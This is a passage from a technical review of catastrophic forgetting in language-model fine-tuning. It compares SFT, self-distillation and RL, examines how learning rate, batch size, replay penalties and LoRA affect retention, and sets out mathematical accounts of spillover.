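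In these reruns, GRPO's learning rate was 0.000005, a tenth of the original SFT rate for the 8B model and a twentieth for the 1B model. The two methods therefore differed in learning rate as well as in the source of the responses. On-policy responses may still make forgetting less likely at a given learning rate, but the 8B model avoided most forgetting without them.

Adjusting the training settings also helped when the researchers trained a model on two tasks in a row. After SFT on chemistry and then tool calls, both at a learning rate of 0.00005, the model reached 64.3% on tool calls but lost much of what it had learned about chemistry. Lowering the learning rate to 0.00001 and the batch size from 32 to 16 for the second task preserved both skills.

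### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) gets on-policy training out of fixed demonstrations. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, proposed it for tasks where good examples exist but there is no reward function for RL. It uses two copies of the same model, a student and a teacher, and repeats these steps:

1. The student receives a prompt and writes its own answer.
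2. The teacher receives the same prompt with the demonstration added, and an instruction to give a response of its own.
3. The program runs the teacher over the student's answer and records the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token at each position.
4. It updates the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
5. It moves the teacher's weights slightly towards the student's.

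If ŷ is the student's answer, the loss in step 4 is

loss = Σ KL(teacher's next-token probabilities ‖ student's next-token probabilities),

where the sum runs over the positions in ŷ. Step 5 sets

new teacher = (1 − α) × old teacher + α × student.

Joshi and colleagues tried α = 0.01 and α = 0.05. The original model's weight in the teacher halves about every 69 updates at 0.01 and about every 14 updates at 0.05.

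The teacher's only advantage over the student is the demonstration in its prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of tool-use examples without a demonstration and 100% with one. A perfect score is unsurprising when the prompt contains a correct answer, but the researchers also read 50 of the teacher's answers and found sound reasoning in all of them. The teacher's KL divergence from the starting model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for an SFT model, so the student needed to change less to match the teacher.

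SDFT can also be described as RL with a reward calculated from the demonstration:

reward = log p(answer | prompt, demonstration) − log p(answer | prompt).

An answer gets a high reward if the model is more likely to give it after seeing the demonstration. This derivation uses the reverse KL, with the student as P, but Shenfeld and colleagues got better results with the forward KL in the loss above. This suggests that the direction of the KL, which Chen and colleagues used to contrast SFT with RL, matters less than whether training uses the model's own answers.

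### SFT and SDFT after tuning for both gain and retention

To compare the methods fairly, Joshi and colleagues chose the settings for each that gave the largest target-task gain minus non-target drop. They used separate validation questions for this, except for tool calls, where the test was too small to split. They chose from 21 combinations of settings for SFT and 42 for SDFT, because SDFT had two values of α. The table gives the results in points.

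| Starting model and target task | SFT gain | SFT drop | SDFT gain | SDFT drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tool calls | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, chemistry | 26.5 | 1.3 | 29.8 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, tool calls | 7.6 | 1.6 | 6.9 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, bar exam | 19.9 | 5.3 | 24.6 | 3.0 |

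On chemistry, SDFT produced larger gains than SFT but also more forgetting. The two methods differed little on tool calls. On the bar exam, SDFT produced larger gains and less forgetting at both model sizes. In the 7B model, the drop from forgetting was 4.5 points smaller with SDFT, a difference of more than four standard errors.

Mathematics accounts for much of that difference. After SFT on bar-exam questions, the 7B model's MATH score fell by 19 points and the 14B model's by 20, compared with 2 and 4 points after SDFT. But the 7B model's IFEval score fell by about 23 points with either method.

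The choice of settings depends on how much forgetting is acceptable. When the researchers scored settings by subtracting the average drop from the gain, they accepted a 9.9-point loss in the 7B model because its bar-exam score rose by 23.3 points. When they allowed a drop of at most 3 points, the best gain on the bar exam was 7.3 points for SFT and 18.5 for SDFT. With a 2-point limit, SFT's gain was still 7.3 points, but SDFT's fell to 8.6. SDFT therefore has an advantage on some tasks, but training it takes about 1.9 times the resources.

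Both SFT and SDFT could cause severe forgetting when the researchers tuned them for target-task accuracy alone. For SFT on chemistry, tuning this way added 2.2 points to the target-task gain and 7.1 points to the drop in other capabilities. SDFT tolerated a wider range of learning rates than SFT.

The spread between seeds also directly measures noise on unrelated tasks. For ten of the twelve results in the table, the average over the nine retention categories had a standard deviation of 0.6 points or less. The other two, both for the bar exam, had standard deviations of 1.1 and 1.7. The 4.4 points from the Greek study is therefore far too high for an average like this, although a single benchmark usually varies more than an average of nine.

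### Finding safe settings

Most of the losses were on generative benchmarks. At the highest learning rate, scores on these fell by about 20 to 49 points across the three tasks and both methods, while scores on tests with fixed options fell by 3 to 8. Two of the five generative categories measure safety, but programming, mathematics and instruction following also declined. This fits the evidence that fine-tuned models often keep knowledge they no longer use well in written answers. Joshi and colleagues suggest checking this by testing the same abilities in both formats.

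Joshi and colleagues looked for a warning sign of severe forgetting that would not require testing other abilities. Neither the distance the weights had moved, measured in several ways, nor the loss on the new task separated runs with severe forgetting from the rest. *RL's Razor* also found that weight changes predicted forgetting poorly. It found that KL divergence on the new task was a better predictor, but Joshi and colleagues do not list that among their measures.

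Choosing settings by MMLU, MATH and one safety test worked better, giving the same choices as all nine categories for both methods and all three tasks. The researchers selected these three tests using the chemistry results, so only the tool-call and bar-exam results are an independent check.

They also propose a search that tests four SFT settings instead of 21:

1. Use the smallest batch size and start with the middle of the seven learning rates.
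2. If the non-target drop exceeds 2 points, try a lower rate. Otherwise, try a higher one. Halving the remaining range each time takes three tests.
3. Take the setting with the best gain minus drop and test it with the next larger batch size. Stop if the result is no better.

If the larger batch helps, the search continues from there, but it never helped in their data. When applied to their existing results, the procedure found the best setting for chemistry and tool calls, but for the bar exam it found one 2.7 points worse than the best. The best bar-exam setting had a 9.9-point drop, so a search that reverses at a 2-point drop is likely to miss it.

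### Why a lower learning rate usually helps

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already reported in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* that a lower learning rate can greatly reduce losses in general capabilities while giving comparable performance on the target domain.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four base models of about a billion parameters on conversations, using a range of learning rates, and tested their general abilities on six tasks. At any given training loss, the models trained at higher rates had lost more of these abilities, and their internal representations had moved further from the starting model's.

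Rofin and colleagues explain this by measuring the effects of a single update. Making an update larger increases the change in representations roughly in proportion, but the reduction in loss grows more slowly. Suppose doubling the learning rate doubles the change in representations per update but makes the reduction in loss only 1.5 times as large. The model then needs two-thirds as many updates to reach the same loss, and its representations move a third further in total.

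They matched models on training loss rather than on performance on new examples, so their results don't show which learning rate gives the best trade-off in practice. Joshi and colleagues measured target-task accuracy on questions outside the training set, so their results help answer that question.

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6 million parameters on English and then on Spanish until they reached a fixed loss. Lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting at first, but below a certain rate, each further halving doubled the number of updates needed without reducing forgetting further.

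### A study in which the lower rate did worse

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) report an apparently opposite result in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked reasoning. After one epoch, or 80 updates, IFEval fell from 64.2% to 54.3% at a learning rate of 0.00005 and to 40.5% at the lower rate of 0.00001.

The table compares these short runs with checkpoints from a longer run of eight epochs at a learning rate of 0.00005. Scores are percentages, and the long run's scores are averages over three seeds.

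| Test | Before | 1 epoch, 0.00005 | 1 epoch, 0.00001 | 2 epochs, 0.00001 | Long run, update 20 | Long run, update 40 | Long run, update 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 77.8 | 90.5 | 82.2 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 88.1 | 95.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 61.8 | 69.3 | 58.6 | 69.4 | 40.8 | 69.5 | 74.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5 | 42.2 | 34.4 | 38.2 | 15.5 | 38.6 | 54.5 |
| IFEval | 64.2 | 54.3 | 40.5 | 41.6 | 35.6 | 45.4 | 68.4 |
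| TruthfulQA, helpfulness | 94.4 | 79.3 | 61.6 | 63.6 | 49.8 | 77.9 | 96.0 |

During the long training run, scores fell sharply and then recovered, in most cases to above their starting level. At update 20, the average IFEval response was 28,300 tokens, compared with 3,700 before training. The test stopped responses at 32,768 tokens, so many probably ended before the model gave an answer. By update 640, the average had fallen to 3,800, so the model seems to have learned to write long reasoning first and to finish it later.

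The low-rate run probably stopped during this dip. Its scores lie between those of the long run at updates 20 and 40 on eight of the nine benchmarks that Ren and colleagues used. A rough calculation from the learning rates supports this. Ren and colleagues raise the learning rate steadily over the first tenth of a run and then lower it along a cosine curve. If the one-epoch run followed this schedule down to zero, the learning rates of its updates add up to about 0.0004. The long run reached the same total at about update 32, while its learning rate was still rising.

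For two epochs at the low rate, the same calculation gives update 45. The scores on MATH500, MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench are within a point of those at update 40, but IFEval is 4 points lower and TruthfulQA is 14 points lower. The total learning rate therefore explains most of the pattern in the reasoning scores but not all of the damage to general behaviour.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Joshi and colleagues compare settings that teach the target task about equally well, while Ren and colleagues compare runs after the same number of updates. At that point, Ren and colleagues' low-rate run had learned much less, scoring 82.2% on MATH500 against 90.5% for the higher-rate run. Ren and colleagues also trained a base model on responses of up to 16,384 tokens, while Joshi and colleagues started from models that already followed instructions. A lower learning rate is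 likely to help only if training continues long enough to teach the task, and long reasoning takes more training to learn than short answers.

The dip suggests that some of the large drops Joshi and colleagues found at high rates might have shrunk with longer training, since their runs stopped after two epochs, or three in one experiment with low rates. But models don't always recover. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, Granite-4.1-8B-Base started at 55.2% on IFEval and was still at 42.3% after 640 updates, and a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters showed little or no improvement on any benchmark.

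### Epochs and batch size

Adding epochs only partly makes up for a low learning rate. In Joshi and colleagues' chemistry runs, a third epoch at a low rate improved the target score slightly with little change in retention, but the score remained below the best from two epochs at a higher rate. Severe forgetting began early in training, so stopping sooner would not have prevented it.

At learning rates below the point where severe forgetting began, training with batches of 16 generally worked about as well on the new task as training with larger batches, or better, and caused no more forgetting. Smaller batches probably had an advantage because they give more updates over a fixed number of epochs.

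Repeating examples is not necessarily harmful either. Ren and colleagues compared two runs of 640 updates with batches of 32. One went through about 2,500 examples eight times, and the other about 20,000 once. The run with repetition scored higher on AIME 2024 (61.7% against 48.0%) and IFEval (63.4% against 59.8%). This makes repetition a less likely cause of the forgetting in Chen and colleagues' Self-SFT runs, although long reasoning may benefit from repetition more than short answers do.

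Training can still go on too long. With a constant learning rate of 0.0001 for 16 epochs, scores fell across most benchmarks, including mathematics.

### Changing the loss

Another way to limit forgetting is to penalise changes on text unrelated to the new task. Marek and colleagues train on

loss = loss on new data + λ × KL(starting model ‖ model in training),

where the program calculates the KL divergence on "replay" text that resembles the original training data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If developers don't have the original data, the starting model can generate a substitute. Given only the token that marks the start of a text, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct produced things like openings of scientific papers and computer programs.

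Marek and colleagues fine-tuned this model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. The penalty removed nearly all the forgetting on three multiple-choice tests, whether the replay text came from the model itself or from another developer's training data. Ordinary next-token training on the other developer's data caused more forgetting than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that the model then had to learn a second new kind of text, whereas with the penalty it only had to keep its old predictions. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, scores fell least on multiple-choice tests, so generative benchmarks would be a harder test of the method.

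Replay also let the small English and Spanish models train at higher learning rates, reaching the target loss much faster without the forgetting those rates otherwise caused.

Some researchers instead change how much each token in a demonstration counts. Lin and colleagues recommend starting with a small learning rate and adding their reweighting method, TALR, when a better balance is needed. Another method, dynamic fine-tuning, multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model currently gives that token, which weakens SFT's strong pull towards improbable tokens.

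Gu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should SFT Learn?*, object that an improbable token may be exactly what the demonstration is supposed to teach. They weight tokens partly by how much the question helps the starting model predict them:

information gain = log p(token | question, earlier tokens) − log p(token | earlier tokens).

A token's information gain is high if it becomes probable only when the model is given the question, and low if the previous words alone make it probable. Gu and colleagues report better results than with ordinary SFT, but they tested mathematics models only on mathematics and programming models only on programming, so their scores don't measure forgetting in other subjects.

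### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Studies disagree on whether LoRA, which trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, also causes less forgetting. Biderman and colleagues found that it does in their 2024 paper, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. Marek and colleagues found that LoRA learned less but forgot more when they pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on educational web pages and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text.

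This result doesn't settle the question, because the comparison used a learning rate of 0.00001 for every method, which is low for LoRA. The Greek study, for example, used a rate 20 times as high. The comparison also used a small model and measured prediction error rather than benchmark accuracy. A fairer test would tune the learning rate separately for each method and compare forgetting at the same target-task gain. Joshi and colleagues list low-rank training among the settings that still need this kind of test.

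Other experiments show that LoRA is neither sufficient nor necessary for retaining abilities. Domingues and colleagues used it at the same low rate, and two of their models still had large losses in ability. Li and Wagle trained all the weights with a KL penalty, and MMLU scores mostly stayed flat.

### Models that are easier to disturb

In 2025, Springer and colleagues reported that later pretraining checkpoints were sometimes better than earlier ones before fine-tuning but worse afterward. They called this catastrophic overtraining.

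Rofin and colleagues attribute it mainly to the way pretraining ends. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end, which lets the model settle in a "sharper" region, where small changes to the weights have larger effects. The simplest case has one weight, at a distance w from its best value, with a loss of ½hw². Here h is the curvature, or sharpness. One step of gradient descent at learning rate η changes the distance to

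new w = (1 − ηh) × w.

If the loss curvature h is greater than 2/η, where η is the learning rate, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, so the weight can't settle there. Lowering η from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises this limit from 2,000 to 20,000, which makes much sharper regions stable. Fine-tuning at a higher rate can then push the model out of a sharp region where it settled at a lower rate.

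Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. In SmolLM3-3B and Apertus-8B, sharpness stayed flat while the pretraining learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning increased at the same point. The timing supports their explanation, but they acknowledge that they have not shown cause and effect.

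Marek and colleagues emphasise limited storage. Language models are estimated to store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which would be 1.5 to 3 megabytes for their 6-million-parameter model. After pretraining on 100 billion tokens, this model could not learn Spanish well without getting worse at English, even with the replay penalty, but a model of the same size with much less pretraining could. Among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less.

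The capacity and sharpness explanations could both be right, but capacity alone can't explain the sudden change in SmolLM3, because the number of training tokens grew steadily. Marek and colleagues also found that models pretrained at a higher learning rate forgot less than others of the same size and pretraining loss, which fits the sharpness explanation better. The capacity limit is clearest in very small models with extremely long pretraining, but Joshi and colleagues still saw severe forgetting at high learning rates in a model with 14 billion parameters.

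Differences in sharpness might help explain why Ministral-3-14B lost so much more than Gemma-3-12B in EMERGE. Applying the noise test to both starting models would be a first check that needs little compute.

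## Mathematical accounts of why a local update changes distant behaviour

A model with two weights is enough to show how training on one example can change outputs for distant inputs that share those weights. Recent theories extend this idea to neural networks and offer possible explanations for why the training method matters, but none can predict how many points a benchmark score will fall.

### A model with two weights

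Suppose a model multiplies each of two input numbers by a weight and adds the results:

f(x) = θ·x = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂.

With weights θ = (1, 0), the output for the input x = (1, 1) is 1. To raise it to 2, gradient descent makes the smallest change to the weights that will do so, because every training step moves the weights in the direction of x. If e is the error to correct, here 1, the change is

Δ = e x / |x|² = (1, 1)/2 = (0.5, 0.5).

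The new weights, (1.5, 0.5), give the desired output of 2. They also raise the output for (1, 0) from 1 to 1.5, although that input was not in the training data. The output for (1, −1) stays at 1 because the changes to the two weights cancel. In general, the output for an input z changes by e(x·z)/|x|², which can be large even when z is far from the training example. For instance, the output for (10, 0) rises by 5.

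Adding (0, 1) to the weights would also fit the example. This update moves the weights further than gradient descent does, by 1 instead of 0.71, but leaves the output for (1, 0) unchanged. It lowers the output for (1, −1) from 1 to 0 instead. The direction of the update determines which outputs change. Shrinking the gradient descent update to (0.25, 0.25) doesn't solve the problem, because it halves both the side effect at (1, 0) and the correction to the example.

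### A lower limit on spillover

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove a similar result for neural networks. They define spillover as the average squared change in the model's outputs on a chosen set of evaluation inputs. The gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights takes the place of x. For small weight updates, the output for any input changes by roughly the gradient at that input multiplied by the update.

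The tangent space of the fine-tuning examples consists of all the weight changes that combine their gradients. Gradient descent stays close to this space when the weights move little. To measure its overlap with the evaluation inputs, take every direction in the space, calculate the average squared change in the evaluation outputs for a step of length 1, and keep the smallest value. Call this value γ². The theorem is then

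spillover ≥ c × (γr/s)²,

where r is the size of the initial errors on the fine-tuning examples, s is the largest change in their outputs that a step of length 1 can produce, and c is a constant. The proof combines three facts. Correcting the errors takes an update of length at least about r/s, nearly all of that update lies in the tangent space, and each unit of length there changes the evaluation outputs by at least γ.

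In the two-weight model, with (1, 0) as the only evaluation input, r is 1, s is √2 and γ is 1/√2. The limit γr/s is therefore 0.5, which equals the change in the output. With (1, −1) as the evaluation input, γ and the limit are both zero.

The theorem applies when the weights move only a little, so keeping them close to their starting values can't by itself prevent spillover. Awasthi and colleagues confirmed this in small models with 80-dimensional inputs. They trained each model on two populations of inputs, then fine-tuned it on a few altered examples from one population and measured the effect on the other. With 32 examples, spillover in a linear model rose from 0.003 when the populations shared no directions to 0.156 when they shared all of them. In an attention network it rose from 0.006 to 0.149. Penalizing weight movement made the updates much smaller, but spillover remained large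 where the overlap was large.

Spillover also grew as the second population moved further from the first. Moving it made the inputs larger, and larger inputs produce larger changes in a linear model. The test therefore shows that distance does not prevent spillover, but it does not show that distance itself increases it.

The theorem doesn't cover most of the language-model runs in this report because it assumes a squared loss, few examples and nearly linear training. Adding examples weakens the limit because γ depends on the least affected direction. The number of output values to fit must also be smaller than the number of weights. A language model has an output for each of some 150,000 possible tokens. With answers of 20 tokens each, the 2,674 chemistry questions that Joshi and colleagues used would give about 8 billion values, more than the roughly 7 billion weights in their smaller model.

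The theorem is consistent with evidence that narrow training leaves traces in a model's activations on random web text. It doesn't explain why a lower learning rate often reduces forgetting, because in a nearly linear model many small steps end at the same weights as fewer large ones. It gives a lower bound on the change in outputs, which is not the same as a loss of accuracy.

### From a changed output to a wrong answer

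Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training*, try to explain how SFT turns right answers into wrong ones. They start from the idea that a model represents each feature of a text, such as a legal subject, as a direction in its activations. A model has more features than dimensions, so the directions can't all be perpendicular. When it reads the strength of feature i, it therefore picks up some of the others:

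reading = aᵢ + Σ aⱼ(fᵢ·fⱼ),

where aᵢ is the true strength of the feature, fᵢ is its direction, and the sum runs over the other features. This interference does little harm on varied text because few features are active together. If two independent features are each active on 1% of tokens, both are active on only 0.01%.

In narrow training data, some features almost always appear together. Fine-tuning can then save space in the model by merging two of them into one direction halfway between their original directions. When general text contains only one of them, the merged direction makes both seem present at half strength. This false signal can favour the wrong next token, and the prediction changes if the signal is larger than the correct token's lead.

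The theory could help explain why fine-tuning harms long written answers more than multiple-choice answers. If each token had a 0.1% chance of flipping, an answer of 1,000 tokens would have a 63% chance of containing at least one flip. Many flips would be harmless, such as a change of wording, but a wrong step in a calculation can make the later steps wrong too.

To test the theory, Chen, Zhu and Wang compared the score of the correct token with the scores of competing tokens on general text, before and after fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B. After ordinary training on GSM8K and some general examples, 2.3 million of these comparisons went from right to wrong and 5.7 million from wrong to right. The starting model had 18.6 million wrong comparisons, so 15.1 million should have been wrong after training, but they report 4.4 million. Either the totals are unreliable or they count something other than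 the stated definition.

They also developed a loss called AEGIS, which penalises changes in the correct token's lead on general text. Across three fine-tuning tasks, it produced 26% to 35% fewer new errors of this kind than the average of seven other methods. In all 42 combinations of three models and 14 tasks, its average score on 44 general benchmarks was higher than that of ordinary SFT, usually by one to three points. Many of these gains are smaller than the variation between seeds that the researchers allow for, but noise alone would not produce a gain in every combination.

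AEGIS's success is only weak support for the theory, because a penalty on changing the model's predictions for general text should reduce forgetting whatever its cause. The counts show that close decisions flip, but not that features merge. The derivation assumes that each feature has its own set of idealised weights, and it describes the arrangement of features that would best suit the narrow data. A run of a few hundred updates may stop long before reaching that arrangement. The theory can predict whether a given push will flip an answer, but not how large the push will be.

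### Why RL tends to stay near the starting model

*RL's Razor* includes a theorem about the difference between RL and SFT. It begins with a lemma on rejection sampling, which means sampling answers from a model and keeping only the correct ones. Suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C, and both B and C are correct.

| Answer | Starting model | After rejection sampling | Always B | Always C |
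|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (correct) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| C (correct) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| KL divergence from the starting model | – | 0.69 | 0.92 | 2.30 |

Rejection sampling divides the probability of each correct answer by the total probability of all correct answers, 0.5, so B remains four times as likely as C. According to the lemma, no other distribution that always gives a correct answer has a smaller KL divergence from the starting model, measured as KL(new ‖ starting). Here that divergence is −log(0.5) = 0.69. For a question that the model gets right only 5% of the time, it would be 3.0. Even the smallest change that makes a model always answer correctly must therefore be larger on tasks where it rarely succeeds.

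The theorem models RL as repeated rejection sampling. In each round, a 0-or-1 reward selects the current model's correct answers, and training moves the model towards that filtered distribution. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this process leads to the always-correct model with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. SFT has no such tendency, so demonstrations that always give answer C move the model towards the last column of the table.

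The conditions are strict. The set of answers must be finite, and the possible models must form an exponential family, a class that neural networks don't generally belong to. Every model in the family must give every answer some probability, but the family must also contain a model that is always correct. These two requirements conflict if taken literally, so the always-correct model can only be a limit that training approaches. Each round must also reach the best fit to the filtered answers, or miss it by errors that add up to a finite total.

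Small training steps can break the last condition even in the three-answer example. If the model has one adjustable score per answer, a policy-gradient step raises each correct answer's score in proportion to its current probability. B's score rises four times as fast as C's, so B's share of the correct answers grows above 80%. The model misses the nearest solution but still ends up much closer than if it had learned to answer C.

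The theorem helps explain why RL causes little forgetting even without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. It does not explain as well the severe forgetting that Chen and colleagues found with Self-SFT, because the lemma implies that a model's own correct answers are the nearest possible target. Training on a finite sample of answers at a high learning rate probably moved the models well past that target.

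The theorem also doesn't explain why a larger KL divergence on the new task should damage old abilities. In their small image network, Shenfeld and colleagues found that training steps that caused a larger change in KL divergence also tended to point more directly towards worse performance on clothing, but they acknowledge that the mechanism is still unknown. The theory gives a minimum KL divergence for a task, but no way to convert it into lost accuracy.

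### One mode or two

Chen and colleagues use a simpler picture, in which the model's possible outputs are points on a line. One bell curve, or mode, represents its old abilities and another represents the new task. The ideal model would cover both. They measure learning and forgetting by how much the model's distribution overlaps with each curve, on a scale from 0 to 1.

If the model is a single bell curve, it can learn the new task only by moving away from the old one. When its overlap with the new task's curve had risen by 0.9, its overlap with the old task's curve had fallen by 0.64 with SFT and 0.70 with RL. The model forgot slightly less with SFT because SFT tends to stretch the model's curve to cover the new data, so more of it still overlaps the old task's curve.

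The order reverses if the model starts with two curves, one covering the old abilities and a spare one elsewhere, and SFT now disturbs the old abilities more than RL does. SFT stretches the spare curve towards the new data and then moves probability away from the old curve, whose overlap falls by 0.12 for the same gain. RL moves the spare curve onto the new task and leaves the old one largely intact.

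Real language models have many abilities, so the two-curve version is more plausible, and it agrees with the measured advantage of RL. But the result depends on giving the model a spare curve, and it isn't clear what would correspond to one in a real model. Chen and colleagues offer the picture as an intuition and say a proper theory is still needed. An overlap of 0.12 can't be converted into benchmark points.

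### How SFT can lose the old component

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turned this picture into theorems. In their simplest case, the model already has perfect copies of the old and new distributions, and training adjusts only β, the share of probability on the old one. If the two distributions don't overlap, the SFT loss on new data is

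loss = log(1/(1 − β)) + a constant.

The loss falls as β falls, and its only minimum is at β = 0. SFT on new data alone therefore removes the old component entirely, even though the model represents it perfectly. This holds even when the old and new distributions overlap, as long as they aren't identical.

A short run would stop well before β reaches zero. Under the paper's training rule, β shrinks more and more slowly because the push on it is proportional to its current size. With no overlap, β takes about 10 units of training time to go from 0.5 to 0.1, and about another 92 to go from 0.1 to 0.01.

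If old examples make up a share λ of the training data, the best value of β is exactly λ, so mixing in 10% old data preserves a 10% share for the old component. This is the most precise prediction from any of these theories, but it concerns probability rather than accuracy.

For RL, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan assume a target that includes the old component. Training then preserves that component's share, and the pull on its position shrinks roughly as exp(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between the old and new components in standard deviations. This factor is 0.14 at δ = 4 and 0.0003 at δ = 8. Sampling can still cause problems if the old component is rare. If its share is 1%, just over half of all batches of 64 responses would contain no old behaviour, and those updates would push the model towards the new task alone.

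The comparison favours RL from the start. Liang, Jin and colleagues point out in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) that it depends on the two methods' targets as well as their objectives, and that only RL's target contains the old behaviour. The theory includes that behaviour through a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so it doesn't explain why RL usually forgot little in experiments without the penalty.

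The mixture models also leave out the prompt. A language model could harmlessly stop giving old kinds of answers to chemistry questions while still giving them to all other questions. Losing the old component lowers a mathematics score only if the change spreads from chemistry prompts to mathematics prompts. The spillover theorem describes how that can happen, so the explanation requires both theories.

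### Correct answers in an unfamiliar style

Liang and colleagues do include prompts, and they show that SFT can cause errors even when every demonstration is correct. For example, "4" and "four" are both correct answers to 2 + 2, but a teacher may prefer one of them. SFT copies that preference, while RL rewards both answers equally.

The model scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the numbers that represent the prompt, and chooses the answer with the highest score. Each answer's weights are the average for answers with the same meaning, plus a deviation for its style. For the same model and prompt, SFT and RL adjust the averages in the same direction but change the deviations differently. If the model starts with no preference between styles, exact RL updates keep it that way, while SFT raises the scores of the teacher's favourite expressions on any prompt that resembles the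 new task's average prompt.

Suppose an old prompt asks for 2 + 2, and the model scores "4" and "four" at 2.0 each and "5" and "five" at 1.5 each. Training on a new task teaches it to write "five" rather than "5", which raises "five" to 2.3 and lowers "5" to 0.7. A weaker preference for "4" over "four" moves "4" to 2.2 and "four" to 1.8. The average score for each meaning hasn't changed, but the model now answers "five".

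Liang and colleagues prove that SFT must cause some errors of this kind if the teacher's preference is stronger for one meaning than for the other and the new task's average prompt isn't zero. The proof assumes that the model makes no mistakes at the start, and it covers a limited period of training. With enough further training in small steps, the errors disappear. In simulations with eight consecutive tasks, SFT made more errors than RL at every learning rate. With idealised updates that average over the whole task, the gap between SFT and RL disappeared when the teachers had no style preferences.

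This could help explain why Qwen models got worse at mathematics after training on chat answers from stronger models. The temporary errors also resemble the dip and recovery that Ren and colleagues saw during long SFT runs, although very long responses probably caused much of that dip. But the theory doesn't explain why training on answers in a pirate's voice did little harm, or why Self-SFT did so much harm without introducing another model's style.

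The theory covers only single-token answers, two meanings and a linear model, so reasoning styles that extend over hundreds of tokens are well outside its scope. It gives a minimum error rate, which rises with the strength of the teacher's preference and falls with the model's initial confidence. Calculating that minimum for a real language model would require separating meaning from style in its weights. This is possible in the linear model only because the researchers built the separation into it.
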